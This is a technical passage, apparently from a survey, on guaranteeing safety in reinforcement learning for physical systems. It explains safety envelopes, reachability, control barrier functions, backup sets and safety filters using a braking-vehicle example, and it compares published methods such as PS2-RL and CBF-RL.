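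A trained policy is guaranteed to keep its average cost within the limit only under idealised conditions, and in benchmarks trained policies exceed the limit fairly often. An operator can measure the average by running the trained policy for many episodes, but the result applies only to the test conditions. A vehicle that speeds for 3 seconds per trip on quiet roads may speed for longer in traffic, and the algorithm has no data on this unless its training included traffic.

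Average-cost limits are the right tool when harm adds up across episodes and no single episode matters much. Stooke and colleagues give wear on a robot's components as an example. Similarly, if a workshop replaces a vehicle's brake pads after a certain total amount of wear, it doesn't matter which trips caused the wear. A limit on average wear per trip is then exactly the right constraint, and its budget comes from the maintenance plan.

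In benchmarks, the cost budget often doesn't come from a real safety requirement. Wagner and colleagues found that the cost an algorithm must be allowed to incur to make progress ranges from about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 on the easiest. They argue that for catastrophic failures, a positive budget is a training parameter presented as a safety requirement. Their own algorithm needs no such budget, but they still recommend pairing it with safeguards at deployment.

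## Safety envelopes: sets of states a controller can always stay inside

The vehicle from the earlier sections needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, so at 30 m from the wall it has not crashed but must. "Not yet in violation" only means $d\ge 0$. Being safe requires more:

$$h(d,v)=d-\frac{v^2}{10}\ge 0.$$

The value of $h$ is the distance an emergency stop would leave to spare. At 20 m/s, $h$ is 20 m when the vehicle is 60 m from the wall and −10 m when it is 30 m away. The states with $h\ge 0$ form the vehicle's safety envelope. Well inside the envelope, the vehicle may accelerate, coast or brake, but if it is moving and $h=0$, it must brake fully.

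### Control-invariant sets

A set of states $S$ is *control-invariant* if some policy, using only actions that the actuators can deliver, keeps the plant in $S$ forever from every starting state in $S$. A safety envelope is a control-invariant set that contains no failure states.

The set $d\ge 0$ is not control-invariant, because a vehicle 1 m from the wall at 10 m/s will leave it whatever the controller does. The set of parked vehicles is control-invariant but useless for driving. The set $d\ge v^2/6$ is also control-invariant and suits a vehicle that never brakes harder than 3 m/s². The set $d\ge v^2/10$ contains both of these control-invariant sets.

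The union of two control-invariant sets is also control-invariant, since the controller can use the policy for whichever set the state is in. There is therefore a largest control-invariant set within the constraint, called the *viability kernel*. No controller can prevent failure if the system starts outside the kernel.

In principle, elimination finds the kernel. The procedure starts with every state that is not yet a failure, removes each state from which every action leads out of the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes. For example, if the vehicle chooses a new acceleration once a second, at 20 m/s it covers at least 17.5 m in the next second, so the first pass removes every state at that speed with a shorter gap. The next three passes raise the minimum gap to 30 m, 37.5 m and then 40 m, where it stays.

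Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, apply the same iteration to plants with random dynamics. Each pass keeps only the states from which some policy can hold the plant in the set for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. When the dynamics are unknown, they estimate these probabilities from data, so the resulting set is only as reliable as the estimates.

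### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does the elimination in continuous time, working backwards from the failure states. Let $g(s)$ be the distance to failure in state $s$, which for the vehicle is $d$. Let $V(s,t)$ be the smallest distance to failure between time $t$ and a fixed end time 0, if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance is as bad as possible. This function satisfies

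$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\min\Big\{0,\ \max_{a\in A}\,\min_{w\in W}\ \nabla V\cdot f(s,a,w)\Big\}=0,\qquad V(s,0)=g(s),$$

where $A$ is the set of available actions, $W$ the set of disturbances, and $f$ now gives the rate at which the state changes. A computer solves the equation backwards from $t=0$ to earlier and earlier times. The term $\nabla V\cdot f$ is the rate at which $V$ changes as the plant moves. Taking the minimum with 0 ensures that a longer horizon never makes a state look safer. Without it, the calculation would count only plants that are in failure exactly at the end time, and would miss a vehicle that had passed through the wall earlier.

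If $V$ converges as the horizon grows, the largest envelope is the set of states where $V\ge 0$. For the vehicle without disturbances, $V$ converges to $d-v^2/10$. Its gradient is $(1,-v/5)$ and the state moves at the rate $(-v,a)$, so $\nabla V\cdot f=-v-va/5$. Full braking, $a=-5$, maximises this expression and makes it zero, so $V$ stops changing. The calculation therefore also gives the safety controller, which is to brake fully.

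Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe the problem as a game between the controller and the disturbance. In an air-traffic example, the controller steers one aircraft, the disturbance is the steering of another, and failure means that the two are within five miles of each other. The minimum over disturbances is taken after the controller's choice, which gives the disturbance an advantage. Wind does not react to a pilot, but the guarantee still has to cover whichever possible wind happens to be worst for what the pilot does.

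The method handles nonlinear dynamics and sets of any shape, but the memory and computation it needs grow exponentially with the number of states. The standard solver stores $V$ on a grid. With 100 points per dimension, the vehicle's two states need $10^4$ cells, a plant with four states needs $10^8$ (0.8 gigabytes at 8 bytes per cell), and a plant with ten states needs $10^{20}$ (800 million terabytes). Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, put the practical limit at four or five dimensions. Faster hardware helps with small problems, and *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a real-time solver for graphics processors, but on this grid a computer 100 times as powerful can handle only one more dimension.

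Bansal and colleagues describe a shortcut that splits certain systems, including a ten-state model of a quadrotor drone near hover, into smaller ones and solves each separately. If a system has no exact split, the engineer can treat the missing states as disturbances, which gives a smaller envelope that is still safe.

### Control barrier functions

If an engineer already has a candidate envelope, a *control barrier function* can certify it. The candidate is the set where some smooth function $h(s)$ is not negative. In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo showed that a plant without control inputs never leaves such a set if and only if $h$ is not decreasing at any point on the boundary (provided the gradient of $h$ is not zero there). The barrier-function condition extends this to controlled plants and to the inside of the set:

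$$\max_{a\in A}\ \nabla h\cdot f(s,a)\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(s)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The left side is the fastest rate at which any available action can raise $h$. As Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Control Barrier Functions*, a controller that always picks an action satisfying the inequality keeps the plant in the set.

The simplest choice is $\alpha(h)=\kappa h$. The margin $h$ may then shrink by at most a fraction $\kappa$ per second, so it can approach zero but never cross it. For the vehicle with $h=d-v^2/10$, the inequality requires a deceleration of at least

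$$5\left(1-\frac{\kappa h}{v}\right)\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

With $\kappa=0.5$ per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the vehicle may accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s² at 100 m from the wall and may coast at 80 m. At 60 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 m it must brake fully. A larger $\kappa$ delays the braking without changing the envelope.

Earlier versions of the condition required that $h$ never decrease anywhere in the set. The vehicle would then have to brake fully even a kilometre from the wall. Ames and colleagues show that the newer condition is no stricter than necessary. Under mild assumptions on a bounded set, if some controller can keep the plant inside, then $h$ satisfies the inequality for some $\alpha$.

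The hard part is finding $h$. The distance $d$ alone does not work, because its rate of change is $-v$, which the brakes cannot alter instantly. One remedy, the *exponential* barrier function, also constrains the rate at which $h$ changes. With typical settings, it requires the vehicle to decelerate at $2v-d$ or more. At 20 m/s, this allows coasting until the gap is 40 m. If the gap shrank to 20 m at that speed, the required deceleration would be 20 m/s², four times what the brakes can deliver. Chen and colleagues point out that such methods do not guarantee a permitted action exists when actuators are limited. These methods can work well in tests, particularly at low speed, but depend on tuning.

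Sum-of-squares programming is a more rigorous way to find $h$. It searches for a polynomial $h$ and proves the necessary inequalities by writing certain expressions as sums of squared polynomials, which cannot be negative. Chen and colleagues estimate that the method works in up to about eight to ten dimensions. The dynamics must be polynomial or nearly polynomial, and a polynomial of limited degree may fit the true envelope poorly. A neural network can also represent $h$, but someone must then prove that the inequality holds everywhere.

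### Backup sets

An engineer can avoid describing a large envelope altogether by starting with a small one and a fallback controller. The fallback controller, which this literature calls a *backup policy*, must bring the plant into a small control-invariant set $B$. For the vehicle, $B$ can be the set of parked vehicles and the backup policy can be full braking. Write $\Phi(s,t)$ for the state that the plant reaches after following the backup policy for time $t$ from state $s$. The *backup set* with horizon $T$ is

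$$C_T=\big\{s:\ \Phi(s,t)\in S_{\text{safe}}\ \text{for all } t\in[0,T],\ \text{and}\ \Phi(s,T)\in B\big\}.$$

A computer checks whether a state belongs to $C_T$ by simulating the backup policy from that state. A simulated vehicle that starts 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s stops after 4 seconds with 20 m to spare, so its starting state belongs to $C_T$.

The set $C_T$ is control-invariant because the backup policy itself keeps the plant inside. After following it for a while, the plant is still on a safe path to $B$, and once in $B$ it can stay there. The margin comes from the same simulation:

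$$h_T(s)=\min\Big\{\min_{t\in[0,T]}h_{\text{safe}}\big(\Phi(s,t)\big),\ h_B\big(\Phi(s,T)\big)\Big\},$$

where $h_{\text{safe}}$ and $h_B$ are functions that are not negative exactly on the safe states and on $B$. This turns the simulation into a barrier function. Chen and colleagues prove that some permitted action always exists within $C_T$, even with limited actuators, because the backup action always qualifies.

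*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) identifies the main advantage as never having to compute a large control-invariant set. The engineer still has to supply $B$. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a common method, finding a resting point that a simple controller can stabilise and using a small region around it as $B$. Engineers can then approve the region, the backup policy, the horizon and the model before service without listing the states in the resulting envelope.

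The backup set may be much smaller than the viability kernel. A backup policy that brakes at only 2.5 m/s² requires a gap of at least 80 m at 20 m/s. A short horizon also shrinks the set. With $T=3$ s, full braking can stop the vehicle only from 15 m/s or less, so every faster state falls outside the set, however much clear road is ahead.

Chen and colleagues measured this loss on a simulated car whose states were its position across the lane, speed and heading. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability gave the largest envelope, a simple backup policy gave a smaller one, and sum-of-squares programming gave the smallest. When they replaced the backup policy with one that steered more aggressively and braked to a stop, the resulting envelope was almost identical to the Hamilton–Jacobi one. The table gives the methods' computing times.

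| Method | Car: preparation | Car: each control step | 16-state drone: each control step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton–Jacobi | 37.3 s | 0.5 ms | Not feasible |
| Sum of squares | 3.6 s | 0.4 ms | Not feasible |
| Backup set | None | 5.0 ms | 33 ms |

Backup sets therefore move the work from preparation to operation. On the drone, 33 ms per step allows about 30 decisions a second.

Other work enlarges the set without replacing the backup policy. *SafeSpace* (2026) combines the sets from several backup policies, which would help a vehicle that can either brake or swerve. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) enlarges $B$ beforehand and tests the idea on a point mass with limited acceleration, which has the same dynamics as the vehicle here.

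### Margins for error

The envelope $d\ge v^2/10$ is not safe on the wet road described earlier, where the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². A control-invariant set is *robust* if the policy can keep the plant inside it for every disturbance in $W$. If $W$ includes braking as weak as 4 m/s², the condition becomes $d\ge v^2/8$, and the minimum gap at 20 m/s grows from 40 m to 50 m.

On a dry road the vehicle could still stop from 45 m, but the robust envelope excludes that distance at 20 m/s. Engineers call this exclusion of safe states *conservatism*. At this speed, a 0.2 s delay before the brakes respond adds 4 m to the required distance, and a 1 m error in the measured distance adds another metre, for a total of 55 m. The calculation assumes that weak brakes, a late response and a bad measurement all occur at once, though they may seldom coincide. If $W$ is too large, no envelope exists. For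 example, if $W$ includes a push stronger than the parking brake can resist, even a parked vehicle can be pushed into the wall.

A margin can also help after a small error. Ames and colleagues show that the barrier inequality drives a plant back into its envelope if noise has pushed it out, provided that the actuators can satisfy the inequality there. They cannot do so for the envelope based on 5 m/s², because at 35 m and 20 m/s, with $\kappa=0.5$, the inequality requires braking at 5.6 m/s². With the envelope based on 4 m/s², a vehicle at 48 m instead of 50 m at the same speed must brake at 4.2 m/s², which brakes in good condition can do. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) study this kind of robustness in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*.

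Backup sets need more care, because each simulation covers only one disturbance. Simulating the weakest brakes is enough for the vehicle, but the worst gust for a drone is seldom obvious and can differ from one state to the next. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles adversarial disturbances poorly. In their collision-avoidance test with two aircraft, they assumed that the second one flew straight. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) extends the method to uncertain dynamics.

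The 10 m margin shrinks the envelope but protects against weak brakes. A backup policy that brakes too gently also shrinks the envelope but adds no such protection, so a better backup policy would enlarge it without reducing safety.

### PS2-RL: learning the backup policy

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to find a better backup policy. Its framework, PS2-RL, first trains a policy to return the plant to safety, then trains a second policy to do the task within the resulting envelope.

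The envelope starts from a small *base set* around an equilibrium, such as a drone hovering, where a simple linear controller takes over. The base set has the form $e^\top P e\le c$, where $e$ is the deviation from equilibrium and $P$ is a matrix computed from a linear approximation of the dynamics. Yun and colleagues prove that for a small enough $c$ the controller keeps the plant in the base set without exceeding the actuator limits. For the sets in their experiments, they report checking the actuator limits and the safety bounds, but they don't report a separate calculation showing that the nonlinear plant stays inside at the chosen $c$. This matters because the whole envelope depends on the base set.

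In Phase I, the first policy learns to reach the base set from further away. It receives a reward of $\beta^N$ if it arrives safely after $N$ steps, with $\beta$ slightly below 1, and nothing if it breaks a constraint first or never arrives. With $\beta=0.92$, the reward is 0.43 for arriving in 10 steps and 0.19 for arriving in 20. The best policy therefore arrives safely whenever it can, and as quickly as possible. Training begins near the base set and moves outwards as the success rate rises.

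Poor learning does not make the envelope unsafe, so nobody has to prove that this learned policy is good. If the policy fails to reach the base set from some state in simulation, that state is left out, which only makes the envelope smaller.

Phase II freezes the backup policy and trains a second policy on the task. A final layer replaces each action the task policy proposes with the nearest action that satisfies the barrier inequalities. The layer is differentiable, so training accounts for the correction. The guarantee holds for any parameters of the task policy, even before training, as long as the plant starts inside the envelope. The task policy is at best optimal among the policies that this backup policy certifies.

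Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on two simulated tasks with reference paths designed to leave the safe region. In the first, a three-state vehicle must stay within 1.8 m of the lane's centre while following a path that weaves 2.5 m to either side. In the second, a ten-state drone must stay below a 3 m ceiling while following a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 m. They trained each method with ten random seeds and ran 1,000 test episodes per seed. The errors below are typical root-mean-square distances from the reference path.

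| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: sideways error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| CBF-RL | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Large penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
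| Small penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

Model predictive shielding switches to a recovery policy when a proposed action looks unsafe, and CBF-RL corrects actions with a barrier function found in advance. The Lagrangian method and CPO had a cost budget of zero, a setting in which such methods did badly in the previous section.

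The first two rows differ only in the backup policy. Learning that policy cut the sideways error by 46% and the drone's position error by 56%, with no loss of safety. However, the vehicle followed its target speed less closely, with a typical error of 0.80 m/s instead of 0.43 m/s. The large penalty also produced 10,000 safe episodes in the lane task, so a perfect test record alone does not show that a policy is guaranteed to be safe.

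The gains came from a larger envelope. In the lane task, the share of tested states from which the backup policy could recover within one second rose from 23% to 33%. No controller could recover from some of the remaining states. With a separately trained policy and a three-second horizon, the envelope covered 98.18% of the one computed by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, though Yun and colleagues compared them at only one speed, 5 m/s. For the drone, the share rose from 60% to 84% overall and from 35.5% to 69.3% near the ceiling. The drone states came from around the loop, so these figures do not measure coverage of the whole ten-dimensional space, and computing the true kernel on a grid is infeasible.

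Yun and colleagues ran two further tests with the drone. When they removed the final layer from a trained policy, the drone broke through the ceiling in every episode, so the policy had not learned to respect the constraint by itself. Adding the layer to a policy trained without it made every episode safe, but training with the layer in place gave tracking errors 41–45% lower.

PS2-RL scaled well in these tests. Adding two walls alongside the ceiling raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312, but the time per decision rose only from 0.62 to 0.82 ms, and all episodes remained safe. The advance is learning a backup policy that makes the envelope large enough for an agile task. Chen and colleagues had already used a backup set with more dimensions (16, compared with ten here).

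The guarantee assumes the dynamics are known exactly and are deterministic. It also requires a control rate fast enough that the system stays safe between checks. Yun and colleagues did not test PS2-RL on hardware, and they leave uncertain dynamics and perception-based constraints to future work.

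## Safety filters that keep a learning policy inside the envelope

A safety filter sits between the policy and the actuators and enforces the envelope at every control step. It predicts the state that each proposed action would lead to and substitutes a safe action if that state lies outside the envelope. In the simplest design, a fallback controller supplies the substitute. Engineers must verify the filter, its fallback controller and the envelope, but not the policy. This suits a policy that is still learning, because a proof about the policy may no longer apply once learning changes it.

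### The check on the vehicle

Suppose the vehicle is 42 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the policy asks for an acceleration of +3 m/s². The vehicle is inside its envelope with 2 m to spare. Control steps last 0.1 s, so an acceleration $a$ leads to

$$d'=40-0.005a,\qquad v'=20+0.1a.$$

With $a=3$, the next gap is 39.985 m and the next speed is 20.3 m/s, from which the vehicle needs 41.2 m to stop. The filter therefore refuses. To find the largest acceleration it can allow, it requires $d'\ge v'^2/10$, which gives

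$$0.405a+0.001a^2\le 0.$$

The largest solution is $a=0$, so the vehicle may coast for one step. Coasting uses up the 2 m, and from the next step the filter has to brake fully until the vehicle stops at the wall.

The filter has to intervene at 42 m because it cannot act again for 0.1 s. If it ran only twice a second, the vehicle would travel 10 m between checks, so it could coast only at distances of 50 m or more.

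Engineers build such filters in four main ways. The table shows what each would do with the request for +3 m/s².

| Filter | Action executed | Prepared beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | −5 m/s² | Fallback controller and switching rule |
| Shield, with −5, 0 and +3 available | 0 | Finite model of the plant and list of permitted actions |
| Nearest action under a barrier condition | 0 with $\kappa=10$ per second, −4.75 m/s² with $\kappa=0.5$ | Barrier function |
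| Predictive filter, planning 4.1 s ahead | 0 | Dynamics model and a final safe set |

### Switching: from Simplex to run-time assurance

The Simplex architecture dates from the 1990s. It pairs an advanced controller that nobody has verified with a simpler one that engineers have certified to keep the plant in a safety region, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes. A monitor decides which of the two is in control. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the rule as

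$$a_{\text{exec}}=\begin{cases}a_\pi & \text{if the predicted next state lies in the envelope}\\ a_b & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $a_\pi$ is the policy's action and $a_b$ is the fallback controller's. At 42 m, a Simplex filter brakes at the full 5 m/s², although coasting would have been safe.

The switching rule has to be safe and quick to evaluate. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) groups the options by when the computation is done. The first is an algebraic condition worked out in advance, such as $d\ge v^2/10$, which takes almost no computation to check. The second is to approximate the recoverable states by a fixed ellipsoid, which is also quick to check but excludes many safe states when the plant is nonlinear. The third is to prove safety during operation, which moves the computation to run time.

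A filter can also switch rapidly between the policy and the fallback controller if it returns control as soon as the policy's action passes the check. Suppose the envelope allows for wet brakes and requires a gap of $v^2/8$, but the road is dry and the fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s². Each step of full braking then adds to the margin. A policy that keeps proposing to coast passes the check about every fifth step, so the brakes release for a tenth of a second twice a second. Returning control only after the margin has grown by several metres would avoid this.

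*Run-time assurance* is the broader name for placing a monitor and a fallback between an unverified controller and the plant. The fallback can be as simple as the fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre in an aircraft's automatic system for avoiding the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* also describes a version in which the filter simulates the fallback controller during operation, so engineers don't have to verify it in advance. The filter keeps the most recent trajectory that passed the check, and the plant can always revert to it. The component-based version of Simplex applies the idea to systems with many controllers. Each component has a contract that states what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return, and the monitors check that the contracts hold.

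### Shields from temporal logic

Some safety rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, after a passenger presses a stop button, the vehicle must brake until it is parked. No set of distances and speeds can express this, because the same distance and speed may be acceptable before the button is pressed and unacceptable afterwards. Temporal logic can express it:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{crash}\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}\big(\text{stop request}\rightarrow(\text{braking}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{parked})\big).$$

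Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step", and $x\ \mathbf{W}\ y$ means that $x$ holds until $y$ becomes true, or forever if $y$ never does. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, turned such rules into filters for reinforcement learning. A program synthesises the shield as follows:

1. It translates the formula into a finite automaton that tracks the relevant history. The vehicle's automaton remembers whether a stop request is pending, and it enters an error state if the vehicle breaks a rule.
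2. It combines the automaton with a finite model of the plant, which lists every next state that each action might lead to.
3. It treats the combination as a game in which the shield chooses actions and the environment picks the worst possible result. It then removes states from which the environment can force an error, repeating this until nothing changes.
4. For every remaining state, it lists the actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state.

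Step 3 applies the elimination procedure from the previous section to a state that includes some memory. In service, the shield only looks up the list. It can give the list to the policy before the policy chooses, or check the choice afterwards and replace it if necessary.

The finite model has to be conservative. If one cell covers gaps of 42–43 m and speeds of 20–21 m/s, the shield must treat every state in it like the worst one, a 42 m gap at 21 m/s. A vehicle at that speed needs 44.1 m to stop, so the shield excludes the whole cell, including its safe states. Finer cells exclude fewer safe states but make the model larger.

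When a shield replaces an action, several safe ones may be available. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) notes that existing shields commonly pick one at random or use a fixed fallback controller, ignoring the effect on later performance. The paper's shield simulates the safe options and uses the predictions to choose among them. At 42 m, choosing at random would mean full braking half the time, while choosing by predicted reward could allow coasting.

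Other recent work covers more kinds of safety rules. *RECREG* (2026) covers regular safety properties, whose violations a finite automaton can recognise, and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) covers limits on the probability of a violation.

### The nearest permitted action

With continuous actions, the filter can look for the smallest correction that makes the policy's action safe. If $h$ is a control barrier function, the filter solves

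$$\min_a\ \lVert a-a_\pi\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h\cdot f(s,a)\ge-\kappa h(s).$$

In most mechanical systems, the rate of change of the state is linear in the action. The condition then has the form $p^\top a\ge q$, where $p$ and $q$ depend only on the state. A problem with a squared objective and linear conditions is a *quadratic programme*, and with a single condition it has an explicit solution. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use this solution to avoid running an optimiser at every training step:

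$$a_{\text{safe}}=a_\pi+\frac{\max(0,\;q-p^\top a_\pi)}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,p.$$

For the vehicle, $p=-v/5=-4$ and $q=v-\kappa h$. With $\kappa=10$ per second and $h=2$ m, $q$ is 0. The requested acceleration of +3 m/s² gives $p\,a_\pi=-12$, which is 12 below $q$, so the correction is $12/16\times(-4)=-3$ m/s² and the vehicle coasts. With $\kappa=0.5$ per second, $q$ is 19 and the filter requires braking at 4.75 m/s². Setting $\kappa=10$ per second reproduces the one-step check.

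The advantage over switching is clearer in two dimensions. Suppose a robot has a margin of 0.5 m to an obstacle straight ahead, and the policy commands 1 m/s forwards and 1 m/s sideways. With $\kappa=1$, the filter cuts the forward speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot still makes progress around the obstacle.

Sometimes no action satisfies the condition. *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) analyses a similar filter for robot arms. In some states $p=0$, so the motors have no immediate influence on the quantity that the filter controls. The filter then has a solution only if the arm's own motion already satisfies the condition. These states usually form a large surface in the state space rather than isolated points. The explicit formula also doesn't limit torque,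 so it may require more than a motor can deliver. Backup sets, described in the previous section, avoid this problem because the fallback controller's action is always available.

### Requiring a complete backup plan

A predictive safety filter allows an action only if it can find a complete plan that starts with that action and ends in safety. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, base the search on model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short sequence of actions with a dynamics model and executes only the first. The filter solves

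$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}}\lVert a_0-a_\pi\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{k+1}=f(s_k,a_k),\;\; s_k\in S_{\text{safe}},\;\; a_k\in A,\;\; s_N\in B,$$

where $s_0$ is the current state and $B$ is a small control-invariant set, such as the set of parked vehicles. At each control step, the filter

1. searches for $N$ actions that keep the plant safe and bring it into $B$, with the first as close as possible to the policy's proposal;
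2. executes the first action and stores the rest as a backup plan;
3. executes the next stored action if a later search fails.

Some safe plan always exists after the first one, for the same reason that a backup set is control-invariant.

For the vehicle at 42 m and 20 m/s, a 41-step horizon lets the filter plan to coast for one step and then brake fully for 40. With 40 steps, the vehicle can stop within the horizon only by braking fully at every step, so the filter immediately brakes at 5 m/s². With 39 steps, the filter finds no plan.

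Like a backup set, the search represents the envelope implicitly, and Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that it therefore scales better than Hamilton–Jacobi calculations. However, it has to optimise the whole plan at every control step. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) consider this often too slow for fast control loops, so they use MPC offline to determine which combinations of state and action are feasible. During training and afterwards, a filter projects each of the policy's actions onto the feasible set.

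Schäfer and colleagues tested this on a nonlinear laboratory rig with one degree of freedom. The policy explored successfully, and its training converged on the physical hardware. This is stronger evidence for learning on a real plant than a simulation would be, but a plant with so few states is about the easiest case for computing a feasible set offline.

### Which action gets the credit

Filtering changes the data the policy learns from. At 42 m, the policy proposes +3, the filter executes 0 instead, and the plant returns a reward. The learning algorithm has to attribute that reward to one of the two actions.

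In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compare the two choices for filters that pick the nearest safe action. In *safe-environment* learning, the algorithm credits the proposed +3 and treats the filter as part of the environment. The algorithm needs no changes and keeps any theoretical guarantees it had. In *safe-policy* learning, it credits the executed 0 and treats the filter as the last layer of the policy, which requires differentiating through the filter. The best achievable reward is the same either way. For algorithms that sample actions from a probability distribution and learn only the value of states, the updates are also identical.

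The choice matters for deterministic policies because of *action aliasing*, a term used by Markgraf and colleagues. Requests for +1, +3 and +5 all become 0 and earn the same reward, so the data don't show that +1 is closer to a safe action than +5. In safe-policy learning, the filter's output stays at 0 when the request changes slightly, so the gradient is zero. With more than one action dimension, only part of the gradient vanishes. For the robot near the obstacle, the policy still learns about sideways speed but not forward speed.

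In safe-environment learning, the same problem appears in the *critic*, the network that estimates the value of each action. An accurate critic assigns the same value to every rejected action in that direction, so there is again no gradient. An inaccurate critic's estimates may still rise or fall across those actions, so the problem is often less severe in practice.

Markgraf and colleagues tested safe-environment and safe-policy learning on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a point robot that avoids obstacles, and a building's energy system. With a deterministic policy and no remedy for aliasing, safe-environment learning clearly did better on every task except the pendulum, where the two were close. Several safe-policy runs failed to converge.

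A common remedy is to subtract a penalty $w\lVert a_\pi-a_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2$ from the reward. With $w=0.5$, an action of +3 at 42 m lowers the reward by 4.5 points and an action of +1 lowers it by 0.5, which encourages the policy to choose smaller actions. A badly chosen penalty makes learning worse but does not make the plant less safe, because the filter still enforces the constraint. Large penalties reduced performance on the pendulum. For the point robot, whose best route passes close to obstacles, every remedy slightly lowered the reward of a randomised policy.

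Safe-policy learning needs a different remedy, because a penalty in the reward cannot restore a gradient that the filter has removed. Markgraf and colleagues tried a direct penalty on each correction and a second critic that predicts future corrections. On each of the four tasks, at least one of these methods matched or beat penalised safe-environment learning with a deterministic policy. But training took 3 to 12 times as long, and the slowdown was greatest for the most complex filters.

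A controller that adapts continuously can also work against a safety filter if it doesn't account for the filter's corrections. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) combines a barrier filter with an adaptive controller that follows a reference model of how the drone should respond. When the reference model did not include the filter's corrections, the controller treated them as tracking errors and counteracted them. Its parameters grew until they reached a preset bound, which can make the drone less stable. Including the corrections in the reference model prevented this.

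### Policies that come to rely on the filter

A policy that trains behind a filter may never learn to avoid danger. If the vehicle's policy always outputs an acceleration of +3 m/s², the filter brakes in time on every trip, so training never includes a crash.

Yang and colleagues measured this effect in *CBF-RL*. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles under four conditions: with neither a filter nor a safety reward, with a barrier filter during training, with a reward term that penalises unsafe proposals and large corrections, and with both the filter and the reward term. The table gives the share of 1,000 random test environments in which the robot reached its goal.

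| Training | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with it did worse than a policy trained without protection. The reward term prevented most of this dependence on the filter. The filter added little to the unfiltered result (92.7% against 91.9%), a difference that could be due to chance in 1,000 tests. It helped more when the robot's motion was noisy (91.7% against 87.6%), and it also prevented collisions during training.

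Yang and colleagues want policies that no longer need a filter, because noisy sensors and limited computing power make one hard to run on a humanoid robot. Using a policy trained with barrier terms, a real Unitree G1 humanoid walked around obstacles without a filter. It also climbed steps 0.3 m high, which it could not do with a policy trained without those terms. But in the simulated test, about 7% of runs without the filter failed, so removing it gives up the hard constraint.

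Even with the filter on, about 1% of runs failed, possibly because the explicit formula assumes continuous time. Yang and colleagues prove that with discrete steps the margin $h$ can fall slightly below zero, by an amount that shrinks as the steps get shorter.

### Training with the filter or adding it afterwards

The drone test of PS2-RL in the previous section shows what happens when a filter is added to an ordinary policy after training, which the CBF-RL experiment doesn't. The drone was safe whether or not it had trained with the filter, but it followed its path more closely when it had. A policy that has trained with a filter can choose routes on which the filter seldom intervenes. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) therefore uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. *Reducing Safety Interventions in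 Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead changes the filter to replace or project risky actions early, which significantly reduces how often an emergency controller has to take over. The paper presents the first agent for Safety Gym that guarantees zero constraint violations.

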